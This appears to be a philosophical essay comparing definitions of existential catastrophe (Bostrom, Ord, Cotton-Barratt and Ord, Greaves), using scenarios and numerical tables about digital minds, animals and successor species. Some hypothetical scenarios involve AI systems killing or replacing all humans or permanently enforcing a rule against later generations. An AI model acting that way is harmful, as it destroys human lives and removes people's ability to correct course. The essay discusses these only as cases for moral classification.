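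In Scenario 2, the machines never create anyone. If they can't respond to moral reasons, the scenario is an existential catastrophe, because nothing remains that has the potential. If they can respond but never do, it is an existential catastrophe only if never using a potential amounts to losing it.

### Potential destroyed and potential left unused

The word "destruction" in Ord's definition fits a gifted pianist who loses both hands much better than one who never practises. The injury ends the pianist's potential to be a great performer, while the pianist who never practises may still have that potential years later and is wasting it.

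In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Ord explains potential by asking listeners to picture every course history could take, given all the choices humans might collectively make. This range is now vast and includes some extraordinarily good futures. Humanity's potential, he says, is "the value of the best realistically realizable worlds available to us". Extinction would reduce the range to a single future in which humans make no choices, and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would leave only a few meagre futures.

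In the book, Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has "little or no value". In a footnote to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a later chapter by Ord, he treats a tenth of the original value as about the most that could remain after an existential catastrophe.

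Humanity could delay expanding into space for a long time and still keep nearly all of its potential. Galaxies move permanently out of reach every year as the universe expands, but Ord puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion per year. If that rate stayed constant, a civilisation that waited a million years would lose about one part in 5,000 of its potential. It would have to wait more than eleven billion years to lose nine tenths.

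Ord even recommends a delay, which he describes in the interview with Fitch as a "Long Reflection". Once humanity was safe, it would spend perhaps centuries thinking about what to do with its potential. He adds that wrong answers could "squander some of our potential". So he recognises that humans can waste their potential through bad choices as well as lose it in a disaster, although squandering some of it is not the same as destroying nearly all of it.

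Scenarios 3 and 4 are harder to classify because the suffering never ends, which could happen for different reasons. Suppose, in scenario 3, that a world government declares all digital minds to be property and builds an AI system to enforce the rule forever, even against later generations of humans who come to regret it. The minds can then never go free. If the futures in which they did contained nearly all of the value that humanity could have achieved, this is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and it happened when the system became unstoppable, even though humans continue to flourish.

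Now suppose no such system exists. Any parliament in any century could vote to free the digital minds, and every parliament considers it and declines. The minds suffer just as much and for just as long. But better futures remain possible, at least until so little time is left that freedom would hardly matter. On a strict reading, humanity fails to use its potential, but no event destroys it.

One could reply that "realistically" rules this out, because if humans are never going to free the minds, futures in which they do may not be realistic. But if those futures were never realistic, humanity's potential was always low and there was little to destroy. For a catastrophe to occur, a better future has to be realistic at one time and unrealistic later. A slow hardening of attitudes might cause this, with each generation finding the idea of freeing the minds a little more absurd. Scenario 3 would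 then be an existential catastrophe, but nobody could say when it occurred.

Ord's classification of dystopias suggests that he would accept something like this. An article on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes the classification. An unrecoverable dystopia can be *undesired*, *enforced* or *desired*, depending on whether none, some or most of the actors living under it want it.

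The article's example of an undesired dystopia comes from the writer Scott Alexander. The society has two rules: everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates the arrangement, and they could end it tomorrow if they all acted together, but nobody dares to go first.

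Ord presumably doesn't mean that potential survives wherever some combination of human actions would restore a good future. By that standard Alexander's society would have lost nothing, yet Ord's classification includes undesired dystopias. The category of desired dystopias goes further, because it covers worlds that most people with any influence don't want to leave. So humans who never free the digital minds could be living in an unrecoverable dystopia even if no law or machine prevents them from freeing the minds, as long as there is no real prospect that they will decide to.

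This is hard to reconcile with one of the more exact accounts of potential that, according to Greaves, Ord discusses in an endnote. It defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. The best course would be to free the minds, so on this account their suffering does not reduce humanity's potential as long as humans remain free to end it. Greaves rejects the definition because many scenarios, including permanent dictatorships, worry people precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course. Greaves would equate potential with ordinary expected value, under which a choice that humans will almost certainly never reverse can be as great a loss as one they cannot reverse.

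Scenario 4, in which humans flourish and other animals suffer permanently, raises the same questions, but its victims are in a weaker position. If the digital minds in scenario 3 can reason, they are presumably actors who object to their situation, so the dystopia is an enforced one. Hens aren't actors in the relevant sense, so a world that kept them in misery might suit everyone who had a say in it. Such a world could last indefinitely even if nothing locked it in, which makes scenario 4 an especially likely case of potential left unused. The EA Forum article suggests that the lives of some animals bred for human consumption already show aspects of a desired dystopia.

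There is also the matter of whether the animals' suffering is large enough. In the later chapter, Ord represents the future as a curve, *v*(*t*), whose height is the "instantaneous value of humanity" at time *t*. The total value of a future that lasts for a time τ is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

For a classical utilitarian, the curve's height is the amount of happiness minus the amount of suffering at that moment. Ord says the curve can also take account of art, knowledge or the environment. But he notes that including a permanent improvement in the wellbeing of the Earth's animals would require adjusting what *v* represents. So the curve in its basic form leaves out the animals' wellbeing, which is a little surprising given that he insisted in 2020 that the value of human actions depends partly on their effects on non-humans.

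The adjustment makes a great difference to scenario 4. Suppose the best future humanity could realistically reach would produce 100 units of value a year. In scenario 4 humans live just as well as in that future, but the animals' suffering subtracts 95 units a year. The scenario therefore scores 100 if the animals are left out, but only 5, less than a tenth of what was possible, if they are included. The length of the future doesn't affect this ratio, because τ multiplies both totals. The size of the civilisation does matter, as it did under Bostrom's definition, because the 95 units would be a small share of the total for a civilisation spread over thousands of planets.

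### Are Ord's and Bostrom's definitions equivalent?

Greaves describes Ord's definition and Bostrom's 2013 definition as "essentially equivalent". Ord doesn't mention extinction because extinction would itself destroy humanity's potential. He also leaves out the word "permanent", but makes clear elsewhere that he intends it. Greaves reads "humanity" as Ord's shorthand for something like Bostrom's more accurate but more cumbersome phrase.

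Ord's definition also doesn't need the word "premature", since a civilisation that ends because the universe has run out of usable energy has no potential left to lose.

For most purposes Greaves is right. An asteroid strike that kills everyone, a permanent collapse, and a totalitarian regime that can never fall are all existential catastrophes under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Both philosophers accept that humans might have digital heirs, and that the fate of animals could affect the value of the future without making animals bearers of the potential. Bostrom's category of flawed realization also raises the problem of unused potential, because it covers only irremediable waste, and it isn't obvious whether waste is irremediable when people could stop it but never will.

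In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Ord accepts "Earth-originating intelligent life" as roughly what he means by humanity. But if humans went extinct and "some other intelligent life started off again", he would not want to count that life, even though it would technically fit the phrase. Scenario 5 is therefore an existential catastrophe for Ord, as it is for Bostrom on the lineage reading.

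This answer is hard to reconcile with Ord's reason for naming humans. If humans have their special role because they respond to moral reasons, a later species that also responds to them could fill the same role. The upwards force would vanish from the world and then return millions of years later. Ord is surely right to call this outcome lucky, but luck wouldn't disqualify the new species from the role. The new species would lack a connection to humans, and moral responsiveness can't explain why that connection should be necessary.

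The larger difference is that Ord's definition refers to moral responsiveness, while Bostrom's refers to intelligence. A being might have every capacity listed in Bostrom's note 13, from language to cumulative culture, and still not respond to any moral reason. The table compares three kinds of machine that humans might build. Its last column is based on the assumption that only sentient beings are moral patients.

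| Kind of machine | Bearer for Bostrom? | Bearer by the test in Ord's book? | Beneficiary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels, but can neither do science nor reason morally | No | No | Yes |
| Feels and does science, but no moral reason moves it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does science and reasons morally, but feels nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Ord and Bostrom disagree about the machines that can feel and do science but are unresponsive to morality. If these machines replaced humans and made each other miserable, both would call the outcome an existential catastrophe, but for different reasons. Ord would not count the machines as humanity's successors, while Bostrom would count them and say that they had wasted the future.

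But suppose these machines fill the galaxy with wonderful lives. Their designers made them enjoy each other's company and cooperate by instinct, as bees do. If value is a simple sum of good lives, Bostrom would have to call this a success. Under the test in Ord's book, the machines' takeover destroys humanity's potential because no moral agents remain. They might well count as heirs under the test in the podcast, since they bring about a very good future. The book presumably gives Ord's more considered view, but he discusses digital successors specifically in the podcast. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions agree here only if the podcast's test is the right one.

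This would matter to anyone designing a successor to humanity. Under Bostrom's definition, the designer would need to make the new beings capable and their lives worth living. Under Ord's, the designer would also need to keep them open to moral argument. One practical reason to do so is that beings that live well by instinct have no way of noticing when they have made a moral mistake, such as mistreating another kind of mind.

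The reverse case is less important. Imagine a disease that takes away people's capacity for science but leaves their consciences intact. The bearer of potential in Ord's definition survives this, while the bearer in Bostrom's doesn't. But people who could never again deflect an asteroid or leave the Earth would have lost nearly all of their potential, so the disease is an existential catastrophe under both definitions. So is Finneron-Burns's virus, which removes the ability to reason altogether.

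### Moral agents unrelated to humans

In a post for Convergence Analysis, Aird tries to put Ord's explanation into the definition itself. In Aird's restatement, an existential catastrophe is the destruction of the long-term potential that "humanity (or its 'descendants')" has to cause morally valuable outcomes. Ord uses a similar phrase late in the book, "humanity (or our descendants)". Aird's version is meant to remind readers what the short version means. It is longer, sounds stranger and is perhaps less moving, and Aird doesn't propose that anyone adopt it.

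The restatement clearly separates the two roles, since humanity and its descendants have the potential and the outcomes can be valuable for anybody. But "descendants" is broader than "moral agents". The happy machines that are unresponsive to morality are descendants of humanity in Aird's loose sense, and they cause morally valuable outcomes just by living. Taken literally, the restatement would include them, which brings it closer to Bostrom's definition than to Ord's. Aird may not have intended this, since much of the post is about moral agents.

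Aird also asks what follows if humans and their descendants are not the only moral agents there will ever be. A new intelligent species might evolve on Earth, either after human extinction, as in scenario 5, or after humans had left for other planets, in which case the two would coexist. There might also be extraterrestrial moral agents, now or in the future.

The case in which humans have left Earth shows why Aird prefers not to use Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". Suppose that humans settle another star system and die out there, while a new species on Earth is just beginning to do science. Read descriptively, the phrase also covers the new species, so Earth-originating intelligent life never goes extinct, even though humanity and its descendants are gone.

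If other moral agents are possible, it might seem better not to name humanity. Aird considers defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the long-term potential for value in the universe". This wording is short, favours no species, and makes it clear that the value need not be value for humans.

If potential is measured across the whole universe, the loss of everything humanity could achieve might not count as an existential catastrophe. Say that humanity's future is worth 100 units and that civilisations in distant galaxies will create another 9,900 whatever happens here. Human extinction would then destroy only 1% of the potential for value in the universe. Whether extinction was an existential catastrophe would depend on how likely such civilisations were and what they would do with the part of the universe that humans might have used. Greaves rejects this sort of accounting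 too, arguing that the absolute amount of value lost matters, not the proportion "in some grand cosmic sense".

Aird acknowledges that keeping humanity in the definition also has odd consequences. An event could be an existential catastrophe without being overwhelmingly bad, or perhaps without being bad at all. Suppose again that humanity's future is worth 100 units, and that if humans died out there would be a 10% chance of other moral agents using the resources humans left behind. If those agents would create 80 units of value, the expected loss from human extinction falls from 100 to 92. If they would create 80 units of disvalue, for instance by causing suffering, the expected loss rises to 108. If other agents were certain to take over and would do at least as well as humans, nothing would be lost overall, although humanity's potential would still have been destroyed.

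Aird accepts these consequences and keeps Ord's wording, partly to stay consistent with established definitions. This seems reasonable, because a definition that refers to humanity lets people agree that an event would be an existential catastrophe before they argue about how bad it would be. If the definition referred to the universe instead, they would have to settle what aliens are like before they could classify the death of everyone on Earth. Aird also doubts that the possibility of unrelated moral agents should, in practice, much affect how strongly people value reducing existential risk, because nobody knows how likely such agents are or whether they would do more good than harm, and other considerations seem far more relevant.

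## Cotton-Barratt and Ord: expected value with no named subject

Five years before Ord's *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The definition doesn't mention humanity. They chose it after trying two others, each of which had trouble with an example of a totalitarian regime.

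### Two regimes

The simplest definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider is that an existential catastrophe is "the end of existence of our descendants". They like it because it is crisp and easy to understand, and they recommend the phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do. The subject of this definition is a line of descent, but they don't specify whether a machine that people built could be a descendant.

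In their first example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. By the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the takeover did most of the damage, because after it some disaster was bound to kill everyone eventually.

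Bostrom's 2013 definition correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe, because the takeover permanently and drastically destroyed the potential for desirable development. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply that definition, they replace Bostrom's "its", which refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, with "[humanity's]". They apparently already took "Earth-originating intelligent life" to be another name for humanity.

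The second regime is like the first except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If this takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out something people should try to avoid for the same reasons as the first regime. If it is one, and people then escape and recover, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to treating potential as binary, when the takeover reduces it without eliminating it.

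A defender of permanence could answer that we have to wait and see. Greaves describes a similar dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow, and notes that under a definition based on how things actually turn out, the takeover would have a probability of around 99% of being an existential catastrophe. This is coherent, but people living under the regime could never be sure whether the catastrophe had happened, even after a million years.

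Using expected value, we can classify the takeover as an existential catastrophe when it happens, without waiting to see whether people escape. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value returns to 100. This gain makes up for the earlier loss, but the takeover still counts as a catastrophe.

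Measuring the loss as a fraction has a side effect that Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't discuss. If life under the first regime was barely worth living, so that 2 units remained, the supervolcano destroys everything that was left, which is a large fraction. The eruption is therefore an existential catastrophe too, although the example was meant to give that label to the takeover "rather than whatever event happens to end it". They might accept this, as they accept two catastrophes in the other case, but it seems odd to put the loss of the last 2 units in the same class as the loss of the first 98.

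### Whose probabilities

Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify that the probabilities are objective. The reason is given in the online thread announcing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. If astronomers found a comet on course for the Earth, everyone's estimate of the future's value would collapse. If expected value meant people's own estimates, the discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe. One commenter pointed out that people could then prevent such catastrophes by no longer looking for dangers. Someone replied on behalf of Cotton-Barratt and Ord that they had chosen objective probabilities to avoid this, "but value is deliberately subjective".

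The same goes for mistakes about minds. Suppose people hand the world over to machines they believe are conscious, and a few surviving humans later establish that the machines feel nothing. For an evaluator who cares only about beings with feelings, the catastrophe was the handover, and the survivors only discovered it later.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately leave open the hard question of what an objective probability is. One rough idea in the thread is to imagine an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. This works tolerably well for comets but is less helpful for machine consciousness, where well-informed observers disagree about what the evidence would look like.

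The expected value of the future might also be undefined. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution with no defined average. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that the average of a growing sample never converges. If Wilkinson is right, people who simply add up value and are neutral about risk can't say that any event loses a large fraction of expected value, because the total is undefined. People who think value has both a ceiling and a floor avoid the problem, since a bounded quantity always has a defined average.

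### "Whatever it is we care about"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that their definition depends heavily on the words "expected value". By "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they compare it to the word "desirable" in Bostrom's definition.

So the definition has no bearer. It doesn't require any particular group to survive, and it doesn't matter whether whoever carries on is intelligent, is descended from humans or comes from Earth. The beneficiaries are whoever "we" care about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't explain who "we" are, but given the remark that value is subjective, the word most naturally means whoever is applying the definition (the evaluator). In a pet trust, the evaluator would be the owner, who chooses which pets benefit, rather than the trustee or the dog.

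Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, whether a goldfish, a hen or a digital mind counts depends on the evaluator. It counts fully if the evaluator cares about it fully, and otherwise it doesn't count at all. Torres's suggested phrase, "any future population that we care about", had the same weakness.

The evaluator's values also settle more than who counts. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time, with minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. Some people would think this nearly as good as a future could be. One way to express their view is a formula in the essay,

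V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f is a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. Others would add up the v's with no ceiling, and would see a civilisation that was wasting almost everything the galaxies could hold. Now imagine an event that guarantees the utopia but rules out anything larger. The first group sees hardly any loss and the second sees an existential catastrophe, even if they agree exactly about whose good counts.

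### An event that harms only digital minds

Suppose that human lives contribute 100 units of expected value, digital minds contribute 300, and animals that would live anyway contribute 50. Then an event, perhaps a decision about digital minds' legal rights, prevents them from having good lives and changes nothing else. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists such decisions among the things that could become permanent once AI is advanced enough.

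| Whose good the evaluator counts | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, digital minds and animals | 450 | 150 | 67% |
| Humans and digital minds | 400 | 100 | 75% |
| Humans and animals | 150 | 150 | 0% |
| Humans only | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The humans-only evaluator has read the definition and done the arithmetic correctly. For this person the event isn't a loss, so it isn't an existential catastrophe either.

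The loss is larger for someone who ignores the animals because the animals' 50 units are safe, and counting them makes the harm to everyone else a smaller share of the total. If the animals were worth 1,000 units, the loss to the most inclusive evaluator would be only 21%. So caring about more beings can make it harder for a given harm to qualify. *Are existential risks just about humanity* objects to measuring potential across the whole universe for the same reason. Greaves later adds the phrase "of the future of humanity", which excludes value that would exist whether or not humans did.

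Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't give a figure for a "large fraction", so readers must decide whether 67% is enough. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which also describes an existential catastrophe in terms of value without naming a subject, requires a "near-total loss". On a 90% threshold, digital minds would have to contribute 1,350 units for the event to qualify. That is a lot in this example, but it would be negligible on Bostrom's estimates, in which digital minds could have 10²⁰ times as much life as biological humans.

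### Events that make the future much better

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define an *existential eucatastrophe* as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. They take the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event an *existential hope*. Escape from the second regime would be one example of an existential eucatastrophe. Another is the origin of life, when "the expected value of the planet's future may have become much bigger". Multicellular life and intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that they weren't bound to appear.

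When life began, Earth had no humans or other intelligent life, so a definition like Bostrom's or Ord's would have no subject whose potential was at stake. Cotton-Barratt and Ord can still value the event, because their definition requires only that the future's expected value increased.

But the example doesn't settle who benefits. An evaluator who counts only humans can agree that the origin of life was wonderful news, because humans wouldn't exist without it. A more inclusive evaluator would also count every creature that has enjoyed being alive. Someone who thinks most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life might need to know how the rest of history goes before calling it good news.

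The same decision can also lead to either a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe. Greaves works through the general case, in which one outcome is much better than another and neither is close to certain. Suppose the 300 units for digital minds come from a 50% chance of 600, and a world parliament is about to vote on whether to grant them decent lives. A yes vote would raise the total from 450 to 750, and a no vote would lower it to 150. Making a yes vote more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But if a yes vote were already 99% likely, it would barely raise expected value, and only a no vote would change it much. For the humans-only evaluator, the vote doesn't affect expected value.

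### When evaluators disagree

Leaving the subject open is attractive because nobody has to rewrite the definition when they change their mind about who matters. If biologists established that crabs feel pain, anyone who cared about pain could include crabs when calculating expected value. Bostrom's definition and the one in Ord's book can also take in new beneficiaries, but they require a survivor of the right kind as well. The happy machines that can't respond to moral reasons don't meet that requirement in Ord's book, but under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition they count if somebody cares about them.

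The drawback is that people who accept the same definition can disagree about which events are catastrophes. A commenter in the thread announcing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* complained that the definition makes everything depend on the word "value". For devout Christians, the commenter argued, proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. In reply to a similar complaint from someone else, one of the authors wrote that what counts as a catastrophe does depend on one's moral framework, and that this seems appropriate. Another commenter noted that some believers in the Rapture might welcome a new world war. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more broadly to value-based definitions.

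Bostrom's definition also depends on values, but it always counts premature extinction, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord's doesn't. If an evaluator expects the future to contain more misery than happiness and puts its value at −100, human extinction might raise that value to 0. By the letter of their definition, extinction would then be an existential *eu*catastrophe.

Some people hold views roughly like this. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) invited EA Forum readers to debate whether reducing the chance of extinction was a better use of effort than improving the futures in which we survive. One participant thought the far future was negative on average on its current course, and another thought it could be really bad if people treated digital minds like livestock. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen treats it as an open question whether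 humanity's continued existence is desirable, and mentions artificial minds that people might view mainly as tools.

The word "fraction" also causes difficulties for such evaluators. It isn't clear what it would mean to lose a large fraction of a negative number. And if the future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 999 of misery, its total value is 1, so a setback as small as losing one unit of happiness would eliminate all of that value and count as an existential catastrophe.

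Cotton-Barratt ran into a related problem during the 2025 debate. The debate question defined "our" extinction as that of Earth-originating intelligent life, and a participant objected that an AI could then kill every human without causing extinction. Tremlett proposed counting it as extinction if only an unconscious AI survived, but not if morally valuable digital minds did. Cotton-Barratt disliked building moral judgements into the question, because anti-realists, who don't believe in moral facts, might never agree on what counted as extinction. He gave the example of a mostly worthless AI system with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts.

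This is a good objection, and its first half also applies to Cotton-Barratt's own definition from ten years earlier. One could reply that "extinction" sounds like a plain description, while "catastrophe" has always involved a judgement. The 2015 definition also easily handles cases where a little value survives, since the loss is then slightly less than total.

Greaves doesn't think evaluative disagreement clearly favours either kind of definition. Under a purely descriptive definition, people could agree on which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they were, whereas under an evaluative one they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. That seems right, but the second disagreement is easier to miss. Two people can both promise to prevent existential catastrophes and not notice for years that one of them doesn't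 count digital minds. It would help if they first said whose good they were counting.

### The five scenarios

In this table, the inclusive evaluator counts every sentient being and the humans-only evaluator counts only humans. Both initially expect the future to be good.

| Scenario | Inclusive evaluator | Humans-only evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flourishing digital minds replace humans | Probably not a catastrophe, and perhaps a eucatastrophe | Catastrophe |
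| 2. Machines that feel nothing replace humans | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 3. Humans flourish, digital minds suffer | Catastrophe, perhaps worse than extinction | No loss |
| 4. Humans flourish, other animals suffer | Depends on the scale and on how likely it already was | No loss |
| 5. Humans die out, another species develops language and science | Catastrophe, unless a good successor was likely | Catastrophe |

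In scenario 1, with the numbers used earlier, the inclusive evaluator loses the 100 units from humans and keeps the other 350, a loss of 22%. If good digital lives had been only 50% likely and are now certain, the total instead rises to 650. Anyone who only adds up happiness would judge Torres's scenario, in which fanatics murder humanity and then thrive, just as favourably. An evaluator who also cares about consent, or about not being murdered, can include that in the sum, but it would need a very large weight to exceed the happiness of a whole cosmos of fanatics.

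Scenario 2 leaves only the animals' 50 units, a loss of 89%, and leaves nothing if the machines destroy the animals too.

Suppose the digital minds' 300 units in scenario 3 become −300, so that the total falls to −150. Painless human extinction, with no digital minds ever created, would have left the animals' 50 units, so this future is 200 units worse. Both count as existential catastrophes, but we can distinguish them by their values, which we can't do with Bostrom's maxipok rule.

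Scenario 5 was difficult for Bostrom and Ord because they had to decide whether the new species continued what humans had lost. The inclusive evaluator can skip that question. Suppose the human future was worth 100 units, and when humans die out there is a 5% chance that a later species will do equally well. Expected value drops to 5, then returns to 100 if the species appears and does well. That is a catastrophe followed, millions of years later, by a eucatastrophe. But if a good successor had been 95% likely, human extinction would lose only 5% of expected value and wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Ord would certainly reject that conclusion.

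Scenario 4 is awkward because it continues what people already do. Suppose that permanent suffering would change the animals' contribution from 50 to −250, and that it is already 90% likely. The inclusive evaluator then already puts the animals' expected contribution at −220 and the total at 180. When the suffering becomes permanent, the total falls to 150, a loss of 17%. Had it been a complete surprise, the total would have fallen from 450 to 150, a loss of 67%. So the more likely a permanent wrong is, the less its arrival looks like a catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord avoid this by comparing the future with the best that was possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition reflects the full stakes only if people end the animals' suffering against those odds, when expected value would jump from 180 to 450, an existential eucatastrophe.

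## Greaves: adding sentience and restoring humanity

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2024, in the philosophy journal *The Monist*) compares the available definitions and tries to fix their problems. Two of the changes affect whose future is at stake. One adds "sentient" to a phrase much like Bostrom's. The other adds "of the future of humanity" to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition, which doesn't specify a subject.

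### From the human species to sentient life

The simplest candidate definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves restricts this to premature extinction, for the same reason Bostrom did in 2013.

Greaves next drops the word "species". She gives two reasons why human extinction would be so much worse than the loss of another species. Humans have an unusually high capacity for wellbeing, and their intelligence has let them multiply and raise their standard of living, and may one day let them settle other planets. Neither reason depends on being *Homo sapiens*, so it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if artificial intelligence, genetically enhanced people or a mutated rival species took over from humans, as long as the successors were also intelligent and sentient.

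Vasco Grilo (2024), in an EA Forum commentary on Greaves's paper, partly disputes the point about wellbeing. Grilo agrees that an individual human has an especially high capacity for wellbeing, but thinks the comparison changes if you measure capacity per calorie consumed. Grilo's estimates for six other species range from about half the human figure (pigs) to nearly 5,000 times it (bees). These numbers are very uncertain, because nobody knows what bees feel. But if they are even roughly right, the beings that could get the most wellbeing from a planet's resources might not be intelligent.

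Replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" doesn't quite work either, because humans might leave for better planets. If the definition didn't mention Earth, human extinction wouldn't count as long as unrelated aliens survived. Greaves therefore settles on "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" as the best definition in terms of extinction.

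### What "sentient" changes

In scenario 1, flourishing digital minds replace humans. Adding sentience to the definition makes no difference here, even if the minds killed everyone first, because they are both intelligent and sentient. *Announcing*, the post that set up the EA Forum's 2025 debate on extinction, reaches the same verdict about conscious AI systems that live good lives after killing all humans. William Kiely objected to this in Tremlett's thread and ignored the definition when voting.

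In scenario 2, where the machines feel nothing, "sentient" makes the classification simpler. Bostrom's definition seems to treat such machines as survivors, so he has to judge that they have wasted the future before he can call the outcome a catastrophe. Greaves's phrase excludes them, so once the last human dies, no intelligent, sentient life from Earth remains, whatever the machines achieve. It would still be necessary to find out whether the machines felt anything, which may be the harder task.

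People who think robust agency is enough to make a being matter will object to the new word, because it excludes machines that plan and choose but feel nothing. Bostrom's vaguer wording leaves them room to argue that such machines count.

The phrase also doesn't specify whether one being has to be both intelligent and sentient. If unfeeling machines ran the planet and wild deer survived, the world would contain intelligence and sentience, but no being would have both. Greaves wants a successor to have both of the properties that made humans special, so this outcome should count as extinction.

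Greaves allows one exception, in which the unfeeling AI that replaces humans creates beings who live well. She writes in a footnote that what ultimately matters is that "large numbers of high-welfare entities" exist throughout the long future.

If the AI creates happy scientists, intelligent and sentient life exists again. But if it creates trillions of minds like contented dogs, there is plenty of welfare but no being that is both intelligent and sentient. The definition classifies this future as an extinction, while the exception in the footnote suggests that it might be fine. By that standard, no particular kind of being has to survive, provided that enough beneficiaries eventually live well.

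Scenario 5, where another species develops language and science after humans die out, depends on whether an extinction can be temporary. Grilo argues that human extinction would not meet Greaves's definition if such a species was very likely to evolve, and tries to estimate how likely that is. Suppose that an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, at the time of the last mass extinction, kills everyone. Grilo assumes an average wait of 132 million years for a new intelligent, sentient species, twice the time since that impact, and assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no such species appears in time is

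e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000.

I would not put much weight on this figure.

It rests on a single case, which is misleading because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to measure how long that took. Greaves lists the origin of intelligence among the events that may have been very unlikely beforehand. Grilo also quotes an earlier paper in which Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of humanity re-evolving at close to zero.

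### Value that depends on humanity

Greaves thinks that a definition limited to extinction leaves out too much, such as permanent tyranny or a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. She therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse.

One version of this idea measures the value that an event actually destroys. Under this version, helping someone across a road could be an existential catastrophe, because it can affect which people are born later, which might lead to a permanent tyranny a century afterwards. Greaves doesn't think this odd result does any harm, since nobody could have predicted the tyranny, but finds it more natural to measure the loss in expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did.

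Greaves adds the words "of the future of humanity" to their definition. She defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes any value that would exist either way. In the earlier example, where humanity's future is worth 100 units and distant civilisations contribute 9,900, extinction therefore destroys all of the relevant value rather than 1%.

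Greaves explains that she doesn't mean the added words to exclude effects on non-humans whose lives can go well or badly. If humans shaded the Earth from the brightening sun, as Ord hopes, and so gave animals 30 units of good life they would otherwise have missed, the value of humanity's future would include those 30 units. It would not include the good lives of animals that would have existed anyway.

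Subtracting the aliens in this way works only if value adds up. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines theories on which it doesn't, including average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose there are 1,000 aliens with a welfare of 5 each, and humanity's future would contain 1,000 people with a welfare of 3 each. Humanity's survival would lower the average from 5 to 4, so an average utilitarian would count it as bad. If the aliens had a welfare of 1 each, the same human future would raise the average from 1 to 2. On this theory, the value of humanity's future therefore depends on how well off the aliens are.

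### The test

Greaves's test compares two drops in expected value. Let N be the expected value of everything as things stand, C the expected value if the event happens, and X the expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if

N − C > α(N − X)

where α is whatever counts as a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. N − X is the benchmark. Because it is a difference, adding the same amount to every possible future changes nothing, and nobody has to decide which future is worth exactly zero.

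In the 450-unit example from the previous section, humans contribute 100 units, digital minds 300, and animals that would live anyway 50. If humanity went extinct now, nobody would create the digital minds and only the animals' 50 units would remain. The benchmark is therefore 450 − 50, or 400 units. An event that prevents the digital minds from having good lives removes 300 units, which is 75% of the benchmark. This meets the threshold if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

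Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the same loss is 67% for someone who counts the animals and 75% for someone who doesn't. With Greaves's benchmark, it is 75% for both, and it would still be 75% if the animals were worth 1,000 units. So caring about animals whose lives don't depend on humans no longer makes a harm to digital minds look smaller.

In scenario 5, if the event is the painless extinction of humanity, then C equals X, and the loss is 100% of the benchmark however likely a successor species is. If a good successor is again 95% likely, extinction means a loss of only 5 of humanity's 100 units, but the benchmark is also 5, so extinction easily passes the test. If α is 50%, any other event with a loss of more than 2.5 units also passes.

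One could avoid this by calculating X on the assumption that no intelligent, sentient life from Earth ever appears again. The benchmark would then be 100, and the loss from human extinction would be only 5% of it, which is closer to Grilo's view. Greaves does use "humanity" as an abbreviation for such life in general, but it isn't clear from her formula whether she intends that meaning here.

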